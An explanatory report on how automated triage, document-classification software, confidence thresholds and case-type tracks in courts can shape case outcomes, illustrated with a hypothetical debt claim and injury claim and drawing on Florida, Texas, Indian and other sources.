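# How automated triage and classification can affect court outcomes without a formal decision

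## How cases are sorted before a judge sees them

Before a judge reads a new claim, court staff or software check that the papers are complete, record the type of case, and choose the procedure, waiting list and judge. Court administrators call the early part of this work triage, which means sorting cases on arrival by urgency, complexity or type to decide how much attention each gets and when. Routing means sending a filing or case to a particular queue, division, judge or procedure. Triage and routing can both affect who wins, although neither involves a ruling on who is right. In *Managerial Courts* (2026), Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer trace how this work developed in American state courts and argue that legal scholars have largely overlooked it.

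Courts sort cases using fixed rules, trained classifiers, language models and clerks, often in combination. A fixed rule is an instruction written in advance, such as "send contract claims under $10,000 to small claims". It applies the same way every time, even in cases its author didn't anticipate. A trained classifier is a statistical program that learns from past filings which words and features went with which category, then assigns each new filing to the best match. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) classes such programs as predictive AI, meaning systems that use historical data to inform a decision about something new. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text, and a court can instruct it in ordinary language to name a filing's category, extract the dates or draft an order. A clerk reads some or all of the papers and chooses a category.

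### One debt claim, from filing to judgment

In this hypothetical example, a company that buys unpaid credit-card accounts sues one cardholder for $2,200, and the case follows a path that combines practices from several American courts. The amount is realistic, since the median judgment in debt cases filed as small claims in Philadelphia from 2013 to 2018 was $2,182, according to a Pew Charitable Trusts finding cited by Engstrom and colleagues.

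The company's lawyers upload the complaint through the court's electronic filing system, where fixed rules can reject it at once if a required field is empty. Traditionally, a clerk then reviews the complaint and dockets it, entering it in the court's official record under a category and a case number. Some courts have begun using document-analysis software, built on classifiers or language models, to identify the type of document, extract its details and docket them. Engstrom and colleagues report that this software has a lower error rate than human clerks, citing the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports state courts with research and advice. If no member of staff checks the filing, the process is called automated acceptance.

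Docketing gives the claim a case-type label, which later procedure depends on. The lawyer who files the claim may choose the label from a menu, with options such as "debt collection" or "other contract", and a clerk or a classifier may then confirm or change it. Where the court prescribes a standard form, a dispute that fits none of the usual claims and defences may be entered under "Other".

The label helps determine a case's pathway (many courts say "track"), which is the set of deadlines, limits and steps for that category of case. Courts can assign the pathway by a fixed rule, based on the label and the sum in dispute, but in many courts case managers or "tracking coordinators" choose it with help from online intake forms and structured decision tools. Many courts have also begun to pilot AI tools that help match cases to pathways.

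The claim then joins a queue. Some courts run separate calendars for cases involving people without lawyers, and have special staff available for them. Clerks and scheduling rules determine where each case goes, while forecasts can determine how many cases are listed. Philadelphia's main civil court, for example, scheduled more trials than it could hold because it had used data to predict how many would settle first.

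The way a court organises its bench determines which judge hears a claim. Under an individual calendar, the court assigns each case at random to one judge, who keeps it to the end. Under a master calendar, which many larger courts now prefer, judges rotate through stages such as motions, discovery and trial, and whoever is sitting at each stage hears the case. A claim may also never reach a judge, because commissioners, who are subordinate officers with some or all of a judge's powers, handle much of the high-volume work. In the superior court of Maricopa County, Arizona, commissioners, hearing officers and temporary judges together now outnumber the regular judges.

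If the cardholder never responds, the claimant can win by default judgment. Pew found that 70% of consumer-debt cases end this way. In many jurisdictions, court staff may enter the judgment without a judge. The order may come from a template that the system offers for that kind of case, with only the names and sums to fill in.

Some courts check debt claims between filing and judgment. Each year the Los Angeles Superior Court handles about 50,000 debt cases in which the defendant defaults, and it routes 90% of them to research attorneys, who compare the claimant's papers with California's special requirements for debt claims. Researchers working with that court have built a generative AI prototype that flags defective service of the papers or claims filed too late. In a court with no such check, it is quite possible for a debt claim to go from upload to enforceable judgment without anyone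 reading the complaint closely.

### How a route can change a result

Sorting affects a case's outcome if a case with the same facts, law and parties would have ended differently on another route. That can happen only if the other route changes some condition under which the case proceeds, and if that condition matters in the case at hand.

Sorting can decide the outcome if, for example, the company sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had run out. A cardholder who answers and says so should win. If the cardholder stays silent, the court would have to raise the issue itself, and American courts disagree on whether they may. Appellate judges in North Carolina have held that trial courts lack that authority, so how the case is sorted would not help a silent cardholder there. Vermont's courts may raise the issue when it is apparent on the face of the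 complaint. In a court like Vermont's, the outcome then depends on who reviews the claim. Engstrom and colleagues found that checks on default judgments range from rigorous review on the record to a brief scan for completeness. The company loses if the claim goes to a research attorney who compares the dates, but it collects $2,200 if the claim is labeled "other contract" and goes to a clerk who checks only that the form is complete.

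In that example, the route affects how much attention a case gets, but it also determines whether a judge, a commissioner or a clerk decides the case, and when. By the time of a late hearing, a party may have given up or moved away. The route also determines which rules apply. A pathway may restrict discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, and a cardholder who cannot obtain the original account records may be unable to show that the sum is wrong. The draft given to the decision-maker can also matter, particularly if it leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without weighing other evidence properly.

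Engstrom and colleagues argue that assigning a case to a "simplified" pathway frames it and may anchor a judge's sense of what is reasonable in cases of that type before the judge has looked at this one. They also worry that central decisions about how to treat cases influence individual results, which they call a managerial "hidden hand". Such decisions are often made in administrative orders or informal policies that litigants have trouble finding, let alone challenging.

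As an account of mechanisms, this is persuasive because most of the steps follow from the courts' own rules. For example, the rules set out how a case's pathway affects discovery. The anchoring argument is weaker because it rests on psychological research about how judges decide in general, not on a comparison of similar cases on different pathways. The number of sorted cases also does not show the size of the effect. If the cardholder owes the money, has no defence and faces a claimant whose papers are in order, every pathway leads to the same judgment, with some difference in delay and expense.

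Sorting can affect a case's outcome in two ways, which debates about court software often confuse. The first is misrouting, which means sending a filing or case to a place where it does not belong under the court's own rules. The debt claim labelled "other contract" is an example, and the remedy is to correct the label. The second is sorting that works as its designers intended. If the court's rules put every small debt claim on a fast track with little discovery, a correctly labelled claim may still come out differently than it would have under fuller procedure. A better classifier would not change this, so anyone who objects has to argue against the rule.

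Measuring how accurately a court sorts cases does not establish whether its categories are fair. If a hypothetical court routes 1,000 debt claims and misroutes 2% of them, errors affect 20 claims and the design of the categories affects the other 980. Eliminating the errors would help the 20, but they would then be subject to the same design as the rest.

The older categories may have been poorly chosen. In 2016 a committee of the Conference of Chief Justices concluded that the type of case and the sum in dispute do not reliably predict how much judicial management a case needs. A $2,200 claim against a victim of identity theft may need more of a judge's time than a $50,000 claim that nobody disputes. To address this, newer pathways use finer features, such as the number of parties or the issues likely to arise. But this makes errors harder to define. A clerk who records a debt claim as another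 type of case has made a mistake, but two competent clerks may disagree about whether a claim is "complex".

Defenders of pathways reply that a track is only a presumption. Many courts let a party ask for an exception, and newer systems include ways to transfer a case whose features change. Defenders say that treating cases in bulk does no harm as long as anyone can challenge a case's track, and that it tailors the process to each case more than an overloaded judge could. This argument is persuasive when both sides have lawyers, but much less so in debt cases, where the person with the most reason to ask for an exception has usually not appeared. Critics of fast eviction procedures similarly complain that limits on issues and evidence rush the decision and hide the complexity of some cases.

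### Sorting before software

For much of the twentieth century, American judges had little control over the order in which cases were heard. Lawyers and local bar associations ran the civil calendars, prosecutors ran the criminal ones, and elected clerks kept the records. As backlogs grew, courts took over the scheduling, and administrators came to favour differentiated case management, the idea that not every case needs the same procedure. Connecticut became the first state to adopt it statewide, in 1988. The technology was basic, and a 1984 study of the Los Angeles Superior Court found that staff still recorded the steps in each case by hand in log books, which made systematic tracking impossible.

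In many of those early systems, a judge oversaw the choice of track, usually at a scheduling conference well after filing. Later systems had staff choose the track at filing, so cases were sorted before a judge saw them. AI played no part in this change. When Philadelphia reorganised its civil courts in the 1990s, newly hired civil case managers assigned incoming cases to tracks, ran the first conferences and entered the scheduling orders. A case without discovery disputes or major motions might not come before a judicial officer for many months.

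During the mortgage crisis, foreclosure filings in Miami-Dade County, Florida, rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000 within a few years. In 2009 Jennifer Bailey, who presided over the civil division, concluded that the court could not "judge our way out". The court hired case managers to screen each file and attach a "top sheet" that flagged legal and evidentiary problems for whichever judge later received it. A 53-page bench book gave the division's two dozen judges and their staff standard instructions and checklists, and a mediation programme resolved some cases without a judge. A task force later considered formal tracks and sending all of a particular bank's cases to one judge, who could then watch its tactics. These measures and proposals relied on people, but they contained nearly every element of present-day automated triage, including a summary of what the judge should look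 for.

The fair comparison for a sorting program is a clerk with the same filings and the same rules, because a court with no sorting is not a realistic alternative. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, someone has to be responsible for moving a case from filing to disposition. If the court declines, the job falls to the parties, and in a typical debt case only the claimant is present to do it. The problem is broad, since by 2015 at least one side lacked a lawyer in roughly three-quarters of civil cases in state courts.

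Bailey told the researchers that assigning cases to pathways used to require a person to sort them, "so it just never happened." The practice spread once basic case-management systems could sort by case type. In some courts, then, software replaced a single procedure for everyone, not careful human triage. Staff in those courts still decided when cases were heard and by whom.

Few direct comparisons exist. In one blinded simulation with real case materials, nearly seventy law students reviewed requests for default judgment, and those using an AI assistant were significantly faster and more accurate than those without one. This suggests the tool is useful as an aid, but the participants were students, not experienced court attorneys. The simulation also compared people with and without software, so it provides little evidence about software that acts alone.

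Manual and automated sorting also differ in ways that error rates don't capture. A bad rule in a shared system affects every similar filing until someone changes it, whereas a careless clerk affects only the files on one desk. One company, Tyler Technologies, supplies the case-management systems of about half of American state courts. Automation also has advantages. In Johnson County, Kansas, the family court uses an online survey of yes-or-no questions to choose a pathway, and the judge learns only which pathway was chosen. A human interviewer would have heard accusations that had not been screened under the rules of evidence. The drawback is that parents must reduce a family dispute to yes-or-no answers.

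### How many courts use these tools

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of courts that sort cases with software. The existing catalogues and overviews count tools, countries or people instead.

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, has the largest catalogue of AI tools in the judiciary. Its *1st report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2025) counted 125 tools, most of them European, and concluded that current systems have significant limitations and need human oversight. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a copy of the catalogue as it stood on 19 February 2026, listed 243 entries under eight headings, including 43 for triage, allocation and workflow automation and 70 for decision support.

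The apparent near doubling in a year probably overstates the growth in use. One system may appear under two headings, some entries may be older tools that CEPEJ had only just heard about, and a single entry could cover one courthouse or a whole country. In June 2026 CEPEJ adopted its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), which draws on the same catalogue, and acknowledged in its decisions how much work it takes to keep the catalogue up to date. A CEPEJ advisory paper lists the automatic assignment of cases to the appropriate chambers among the benefits of AI, but also warns of major risks to fair and transparent justice.

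The OECD's *Justice*, an overview of AI in government, reports that courts in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, France, Greece, Slovenia and Spain use AI to route cases, summarise rulings and manage records. It lists these uses together, so not all seven countries necessarily use AI to route cases. Its clearest example of triage is PretorIA, which helps Colombia's Constitutional Court pre-select cases for review from more than 600,000 petitions a year for the protection of basic rights. The system checks petitions for criteria that the court has defined in advance.

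NCSC's *Leveraging AI to reshape the future of courts* recommends using AI for scheduling and for classifying documents and cases, and describes a forum of more than 150 court professionals working on such projects. This is a sign of interest, but the United States has roughly 16,000 local court jurisdictions and a mix of often outdated computer systems. Ferrari and colleagues describe American courts as cautious and fragmented, with many pilot projects and fewer systems built specifically for courts than in Brazil or China.

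Sorting by staff and fixed rules is much better documented. Engstrom and colleagues list fourteen states, in what they call an incomplete tally, where case managers and other non-judicial staff work in teams on general civil cases. They also cite a recent study estimating that fewer than 5% of Arizona's civil cases still proceed under the state's general Rules of Civil Procedure. The rest follow more specialised procedures, so the category a case is placed in also determines which rules apply to it.

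## How software classifies filings and sends some to the wrong place

Before a court can apply its rules about tracks and deadlines, it has to work out what a filing is and which case it belongs to. In some American courts, software now does this for a large share of filings. By most accounts it handles common documents well, but courts and vendors have published few real error rates.

### From a scanned page to a docket entry

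An electronic filing arrives in an "envelope" that contains one or more documents and details the filer has entered, such as the case number and document type. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a set of slides for the Texas Judicial Council, describes how five programs divide the work in one large Texas county. The first program monitors the queue of new filings and locks each one for automated review. The second downloads the PDF and classifies it, and the third compares the filer's details with those in the document. The fourth accepts the envelope, returns it to the filer or rejects it, and the fifth updates the clerk's case-management system.

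A scanned page is a picture, so the software first converts it to text using optical character recognition. According to the Joint Technology Committee's *Introduction to AI for Courts* (2024), a bulletin from three American court-administration bodies, the software in Palm Beach County, Florida, then verifies the case number, captures the document's title and other required details, and passes them to the case-management system. Mistakes in the text carry through to the later steps. If the software misreads a handwritten 3 as an 8, the result may be the number of someone else's case.

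In Florida, errors in text recognition are likely to affect self-represented litigants (parties without a lawyer) more than anyone else. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rules of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2025) requires lawyers to file online but lets self-represented litigants submit paper, which the clerk then scans. Lawyers mostly upload files that already contain readable text.

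Once the text is ready, a classifier typically gives each possible document type a probability and picks the highest. The probabilities add up to 1, so a filing that fits none of the court's categories still ends up in one of them, unless the list includes a "none of these" option. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) at Softplan, a Brazilian software company, propose a classifier with such an option. Their main example is a public legal office that has to send incoming court communications to the right unit. A general language model is awkward for this job, they write, because its choice can depend on the order in which the options appear and the confidence it reports is not calibrated, so answers it scores at 0.8 may not be right about 80% of the time.

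The score also has to cover every critical fact in a document, because a filing can go astray if the case number, the document type or a party's name is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore defines the score as the probability that all the critical facts are correct. If software gets each of five fields right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in only about 90% of documents.

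### Where a court sets the threshold

The software compares each filing's score with a confidence threshold. It accepts filings that score at or above the threshold without human review and sends the rest to staff. A system can also have two thresholds. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a design that automatically accepts items above the upper threshold, automatically rejects those below the lower one and sends those in between to people.

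At least one product for courts is moving in this direction. File & ServeXpress' product page, *AI Clerk Review*, describes a first phase in which the software flags possible problems for staff. In a second phase, "Automated Thresholds", the software accepts or rejects filings using criteria set by the court. The page also says that staff keep control over every filing decision, which is hard to reconcile with automatic rejection unless a person confirms each result. If a person does, the second phase would save much less time.

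Lowering the threshold saves staff time because fewer filings fall below it, but the additional filings the software accepts have lower scores than those it accepted before. The table shows how this might work in a hypothetical court that receives 100,000 filings a year and whose staff spend 2.15 minutes on each filing they review. That is the average time Tyler Technologies reports for a Texas clerk to review and process one envelope.

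| Threshold | Accepted automatically | Share of these wrong | Unreviewed errors | Left for staff | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 40,000 | 1,433 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 2% | 1,600 | 20,000 | 717 |
| Low | 95,000 | 4% | 3,800 | 5,000 | 179 |

At the middle setting, 1,600 errors a year enter the record unreviewed, or about six every working day. Moving from the high setting to the middle one adds an unreviewed error for every 43 minutes of staff time saved, while moving from the middle to the low setting adds one for every 15 minutes. That second move raises the average error rate only from 2% to 4%, but 2,200 of the 15,000 filings it adds are wrong, or about 15%.

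The table slightly overstates the benefit of review, because reviewers also make mistakes. A court can also set its threshold too high. Muric and Minton identify regions where additional review takes staff time but yields minimal benefit.

Overall accuracy can also hide errors in rare categories. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 filings are requests to protect wages from a creditor, and that the software misclassifies 20% of them. Those 100 errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage point, which readers of an annual report would be unlikely to notice.

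One remedy is a score that weights rare and common categories equally. *HIRA* (2026), a study of document classification in regulated industries, reports 0.85 out of 1 on a measure of this kind. Its system sent 1,945 of 30,233 documents (6.4%) to a person for correction, which took one reviewer about six working days. Even so, the main bottleneck was review capacity rather than computing power.

A court can use test documents to set the threshold. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), which concerns invoices and order forms, describes a method in which the operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, say 1%. The operator then uses documents with known answers, set aside for this purpose, to find a threshold that keeps errors among the accepted items within that limit. The method's statistical guarantee covers only the accepted items as a whole, so a court could meet a 1% limit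 overall and still get 20% of a small category wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new filings resemble the test documents, which may no longer be true once the court introduces a new form or a company starts to file claims in bulk.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds a sensible rule that a system should not run unattended if no threshold satisfies both the limit on errors and the limit on what staff can review. Nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. Courts may find this rule hard to follow because they often turn to automation when staff cannot keep up, so they risk setting the threshold to suit the size of the backlog.

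### What the reported figures count

Vendors and courts mostly report how much of the work the software does, not how much it gets right, which is much harder to count. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) paper *Improving document processing with automation* does give accuracy figures, for CSI/Tyler Technologies software that checks whether electronic filings in Texas courts meet the minimum standards for acceptance. The court began with a single case type, and at first the software got about 60% right. Staff then reviewed its decisions and gave feedback, and the developers trained the models on data from each clerk's office. The accuracy rate is now "almost 95%", which NCSC calls better than human performance.

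This is a large improvement, but NCSC does not define accuracy or give the human rate. The 95% could be the share of document types or fields that the software identified correctly, or the share of accept-or-return decisions that staff agreed with. Which filings the figure covers matters even more. If it covers only filings that the software accepted on its own, about one in twenty of those entered the record with a mistake. If it covers all filings, and staff check the ones with low scores, the record could have far fewer mistakes.

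NCSC also reports that the court stopped running the software outside business hours because staff arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings waiting. Faster acceptance had moved the backlog to the next step in processing. Tarrant County had the same problem. According to committee minutes from Texas Courts (2023), a county official explained that the bots had to stop at weekends because they worked too fast for the staff.

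One of the better-documented systems, in Palm Beach County, automatically dockets nearly a third of the county's electronic filings, according to the Joint Technology Committee. It handles about 12,000 filings a week, the work of 22 full-time employees. The county started with three low-risk, high-volume case types, and staff initially double-checked everything the software did. They now review 15% of all filings, whether a person or the software docketed them. At that rate, roughly 10,000 of the 12,000 automatic entries each week are not reviewed.

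Like NCSC, the committee rates the software above human clerks, but it gives no error rate for either. It also claims that the software never repeats a mistake once someone has corrected it. That is plausible for a fixed rule but doubtful for a trained classifier, because correcting one filing does not guarantee the right result for the next one with slightly different wording. People can also correct only the errors they find. In Charlotte County, Florida, according to Smart Cities Connect, the system sends doubtful filings to staff and learns from the changes they make. This review misses any filing that the system misclassifies with high confidence.

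Tyler Technologies gives a higher figure for Palm Beach County, with over 40% of filings processed "hands off" and savings of $1.9 million a year. The two shares may come from different dates or count different things. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) has no figures but confirms that the office uses AI to process court records and index documents. The office also uses AI to review applications for indigency, which can affect whether a poor litigant has to pay court fees up front.

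The Tarrant County figures are more precise. From April 2023 to April 2024, the software handled 18,358 filings in the county courts at law, about a fifth of the total, and returned 220 of them (1.2%). In the probate courts, it returned 228 of 12,755 (1.8%). These percentages don't measure how often the software was wrong, because a return may well be correct, and a program that accepted every filing, however defective, would have a return rate of zero.

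An earlier set of slides, Tyler Technologies' *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023), reports only 7 returns among 12,240 county court filings and 3 among 8,663 probate filings from January to early November 2023. The return rate was therefore at least twenty times higher in the later figures, although the two periods overlap. A change of settings is a better explanation than filers becoming so much more careless within months, which seems unlikely. The later slides also list "reject" as a possible action, while the earlier ones list only "accept" and "return". If so, the county changed how strictly the software screened filings, and the slides don't show whether the old or the new setting was closer to correct.

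Vendors' more recent claims are larger but just as hard to interpret. Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* reports "93% lights-out processing", the company's term for full automation, in two courts in Fulton County, Georgia. The figure measures how much the software does without staff. By the time of the article, the software had processed more than 83,000 documents, 56% of them after hours. Some were affidavits of service, sworn statements that the defendant has received the claim. A court usually needs proof of service before it can enter a default judgment, so a mistake in processing an affidavit can do more damage than a mistake in processing a routine notice.

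According to Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale*, AI fully processes 90% of family and civil filings in the county's district courts and 70% of probate and civil filings in its county courts. These percentages probably cover only the document types already in the programme, because the county expects to double its volume of automated filings by adding the remaining document codes. A court official says in the article that errors are falling, but the article gives no error rate.

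Simple documents do not guarantee high accuracy. In Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket*, a county that began with infrequent, uncomplicated filings, such as changes of address, reached 85% accuracy. This is below the Texas figure, perhaps because a model has fewer examples of a rare document to learn from, though the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Antunes and colleagues' model agreed with the language-model classifier already in use on 91% of the legal documents held back for testing. This figure measures agreement, so a document that both models misclassify in the same way counts as a success.

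### When a filing ends up in the wrong place

Most classification errors do little harm. If the software files a change of address under "miscellaneous", anyone who opens the case will still find it. An error becomes serious when the court's next step depends on whether a particular document is in the file.

Suppose the cardholder in the $2,200 debt claim mails a handwritten answer before the deadline, pointing out that the debt is too old. The software misreads one digit of the case number and dockets the answer in another case. The company then asks for a default judgment, and a clerk checks the docket, finds no answer, and enters the judgment. The same could happen if the software dockets the answer in the right case but labels it "correspondence", because a clerk or program that looks only for an entry called "answer" would miss it. These examples are inferred from how the steps fit together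 and do not describe documented cases.

There are several chances to catch the mistake. The software can compare the case number with the parties' names, as the Tarrant County system does with the details that filers enter. This check is weaker in debt cases, because one company may be the claimant in thousands of cases at the same court and only the cardholder's name distinguishes them. The company's lawyers may have received their own copy of the answer and know that the case is contested. A court can also set aside a default judgment, but the cardholder has to find out about it and ask, and some people first learn of a judgment when money is deducted from their wages.

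A case can also reach the wrong judge or division. In Palm Beach County, the software looks up the judge for certain kinds of filing and emails them the relevant documents, with no person involved. If it picks the wrong judge, an urgent motion could sit in the inbox of someone not assigned to the case. A new claim sent to the wrong division may wait its turn there, then be transferred and have to wait again at the back of another queue.

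In *How to Avoid Common Florida eFiling Pitfalls*, InfoTrack, a company that sells filing software to law firms, quotes Crystal Kinzel, the clerk of court in Collier County, Florida, on the consequences of filers' mistakes. These include delayed hearings, assignment to the wrong case-management track, and a second, non-refundable fee for a claim filed in the wrong jurisdiction. A classifier that assigns the wrong case-type label could also delay hearings and put a case on the wrong track.

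The China Justice Observer's *How Does the Chinese Court Decide Which Judge Will Hear Your Case?* (2019) describes how Chinese courts, which had long relied on dedicated staff to assign cases to judges, were trying to switch to random assignment. Random assignment makes it harder to steer a case towards a friendly judge, but it also means that nobody matches the case to a judge with the right experience or a lighter workload.

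The best evidence on the value of such matching comes from outside the courts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received lists of cases at random from either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, randomised separately, raised it by about 4 points. Because the experiment studied analysts rather than judges, and timeliness rather than correctness, it provides little evidence about who would win in court. But it suggests that automated assignment can slow cases down even if every case goes where the designers intended, and a count of misrouted cases would not include that delay.

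### Filings the court turns away

When a court rejects a filing, the filer usually hears about it, which is an advantage over a filing that is misrouted without notice. But a rejection can still cause the filer to miss a deadline. If a claim arrives on the last day of the limitation period and the software rejects it overnight, a corrected version will be late unless the court's rules backdate it.

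Florida has dealt with this problem directly. Since July 1, 2025, under the Florida Supreme Court's amended Rule 2.525(f), clerks have had to docket every document unless one of seven conditions applies:

- It lacks the correct case number, and the clerk cannot reliably and easily identify it.
- The case style (the heading that names the parties) is missing or wrong.
- It combines several documents in one.
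- It is one document in several separate files.
- It is a proposed order without a notice of filing.
- It is illegible, corrupt or blank.
- A court order bars it, or the clerk's system is otherwise unable to take it.

In its *Important Notice for All Electronic Filers* (2025), the Duval County Clerk's office also told filers that everything goes on the docket unless one of these limited reasons applies.

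A document that meets one of the conditions goes into a correction queue. If the case is identifiable, the filer and everyone initially served with the document must be told the reason immediately. The filer then has 30 days to act, up from five under the old system, according to InfoTrack. A corrected version counts as filed on the date of the failed attempt. The filer can also ask the court to review the clerk's action. A filer who does nothing abandons the document.

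This is strong protection against software that rejects too readily. A Florida clerk who used a program with an automatic reject threshold would have to confine it to the seven grounds. The last ground is the weak point because it depends partly on what the clerk's own system can handle. It was the most common reason InfoTrack's filings went to the correction queue in March and April 2026, at 35%. The share of the company's filings sent to the queue fell from 2.09% in the same months of 2025 to 1.19% in 2026. The 2026 figure represents only about 74 documents from one company's customers, so it is weak evidence about the state as a whole, but a narrower rule would be expected to produce a fall.

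Fewer rejections mean that more defective filings reach the docket. The clerk may note an apparent defect in the entry, and the court may then strike the document. The rule also does less for misrouted filings than for rejected ones, because the duty to notify applies only to documents in the correction queue. If software dockets an answer in the wrong case, this part of the rule does not require anyone to tell the filer. An answer in the queue is not yet on the docket, so a default could still be entered while it waits, although the backdating would give the defendant a good argument for undoing the default.

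Other systems may reject claims for being unusual. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (University of Cologne, 2026) cites reports from litigants in China that keyword-based filing systems may turn away complex or unconventional claims. The reports include no count of rejected claims, but the mechanism is plausible because a novel claim is less likely to contain the keywords the system checks for.

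India's Supreme Court has so far been more cautious. Its registry worked with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on software that looks for defects in electronic filings. Two hundred Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases there, had been given access to a prototype, according to an official answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2025). The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026) describes the tool as still being piloted. It checks petitions, annexures, formatting and compliance with the filing rules, then flags possible defects for officials. The government says the aim is earlier detection and faster correction, "not automation of acceptance".

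*The Silent Gatekeeper*, by the Indian research organisation DAKSH, argues that scanning pleadings for missing annexures directly affects whether the court accepts a filing or returns it. A lawyer who sees that the software has flagged a missing annexure can add it before filing and lose nothing, but an official who sees the flag afterwards may return, rightly or wrongly, a petition that would otherwise have gone through. The Press Information Bureau gives no figure for how often the flags are correct.

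The human check may also become optional. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published in draft for comment in June, would allow AI to identify defects in new filings if its use is approved in writing and nominated officers supervise and verify its work. But another provision would exempt administrative tools from prior verification once the court's AI secretariat has certified them as reliable, and the draft classes defect scrutiny and case registration as administrative functions. On one reading, a registry could return petitions because a certified tool had flagged defects, without anyone checking each flag. The draft does not make clear which provision would prevail.

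## How a case-type label determines the procedure a case receives

In Hillsborough County, Florida, a lawyer who files a civil claim chooses a case type from a menu, and that choice sets the case's timetable. The *Circuit Civil Differentiated Case Management Plan* (2024) of the Thirteenth Judicial Circuit, in force since January 2025, uses a fixed table to assign more than sixty case types to either a "streamlined" or a "general" track. The clerk's system then generates an order with deadlines and a projected trial month, and the judge signs it electronically. The claimant has to serve this order on defendants with the complaint.

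Streamlined cases follow Florida's time standards for trials without a jury, and general cases follow those for jury trials. For example, the *Standing Case Management Order* (2025) of Florida's Eighth Judicial Circuit projects a non-jury trial after one year and a jury trial after eighteen months, counted from service on the last defendant or from 120 days after filing, whichever comes first. In Hillsborough County, the order for a general case also schedules a conference at which the judge checks progress and sets the trial date.

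Some disputes fit labels on both tracks. A company suing over a large unpaid credit-card balance could choose "Accounts", which is streamlined, or "Contract and Indebtedness", which is general. The clerk goes by the cover sheet, so the company in effect chooses the procedure for both sides. A defendant who wants different deadlines has to try to settle the point with the other side in person, by phone or by video, and then file a motion.

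The same claim may start on a different track in another Florida circuit, and it stays there if the parties do nothing. A Florida Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw requires separate deadlines for the two tracks but lets each circuit decide how to produce its orders, including automatically. The *Administrative Order 2024-08* (2024) of Florida's Second Judicial Circuit starts every county-court civil case as streamlined and leaves it to the parties to object. The Eighth Circuit's order provisionally labels a case "general". *Civil Differentiated Case Management Forms & Orders*, from Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit, lists four tracks for Palm Beach County.

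### One injury claim on three pathways

Dozens of American jurisdictions use a similar scheme, which Engstrom and colleagues call a routing matrix. It classes slip-and-fall and motor accident claims as "simple", or as "standard" if they involve more parties. "Complex" covers professional negligence, defective products, serious injury or death, and cases with several parties and claims. Each category has its own rigid timeline, limits on discovery, and requirements for settlement conferences and mediation.

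Suppose a driver with a back injury sues for $80,000 after another car hits hers. The figures below are invented, but they show the kind of choices made for her when a matrix is used.

| | Simple | Standard | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to trial | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Depositions (sworn interviews) per side | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Expert witnesses per side | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mediation | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory, plus a settlement conference |
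| Her costs | $10,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |

If the other driver was only careless, the simple pathway suits the claimant best. She needs one expert, her doctor, and might have a 90% chance of winning. Her claim is worth $72,000 on average, or $62,000 after costs, and she gets the money within about a year. The complex pathway would give her the same evidence eighteen months later and leave her with an average of $12,000 after costs.

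Now suppose the other car's brakes failed and the manufacturer is to blame. The claimant needs an engineer as well as a doctor, but the simple pathway allows only one expert. If that cuts her chance of winning to 10%, the claim is worth less than it costs to bring. On the standard pathway, with two experts and a 60% chance of winning, she would expect to gain $23,000 after costs. The complex pathway allows the most evidence, but even if it raised her chance to 70%, she would expect to lose $4,000. Too much procedure can therefore defeat a sound claim, just as too little can, especially if the other side is better able to withstand the delay.

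The plaintiff may not know about the brakes when she files. Her complaint describes a car accident, so a clerk or classifier that labels it "simple" has followed the court's rules. Newer systems use automated monitoring to catch cases that need a transfer. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the monitoring raises an alarm when a case falls behind schedule or stops meeting its pathway's criteria. It could detect that she had added the manufacturer as a defendant, but not evidence she had failed to find because of the discovery limits.

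The categories also overlap. A crash that leaves someone paralysed is both a motor accident and a serious injury case, so the rules have to specify which feature takes priority. Courts also assign case types to tracks differently. Hillsborough County, for example, puts "Auto Negligence" on its general track, not the streamlined one.

### Who decides, and whether there is a hearing

When a label sends a case to a commissioner instead of a judge, the effect depends on the commissioner's powers. In Utah, commissioners hold hearings and recommend orders, which a judge reviews, often only briefly. In Arizona, commissioners have full judicial powers, and a party who disagrees with a commissioner's ruling must go to the appellate courts. In some Louisiana courts, commissioners can try civil cases if the parties consent.

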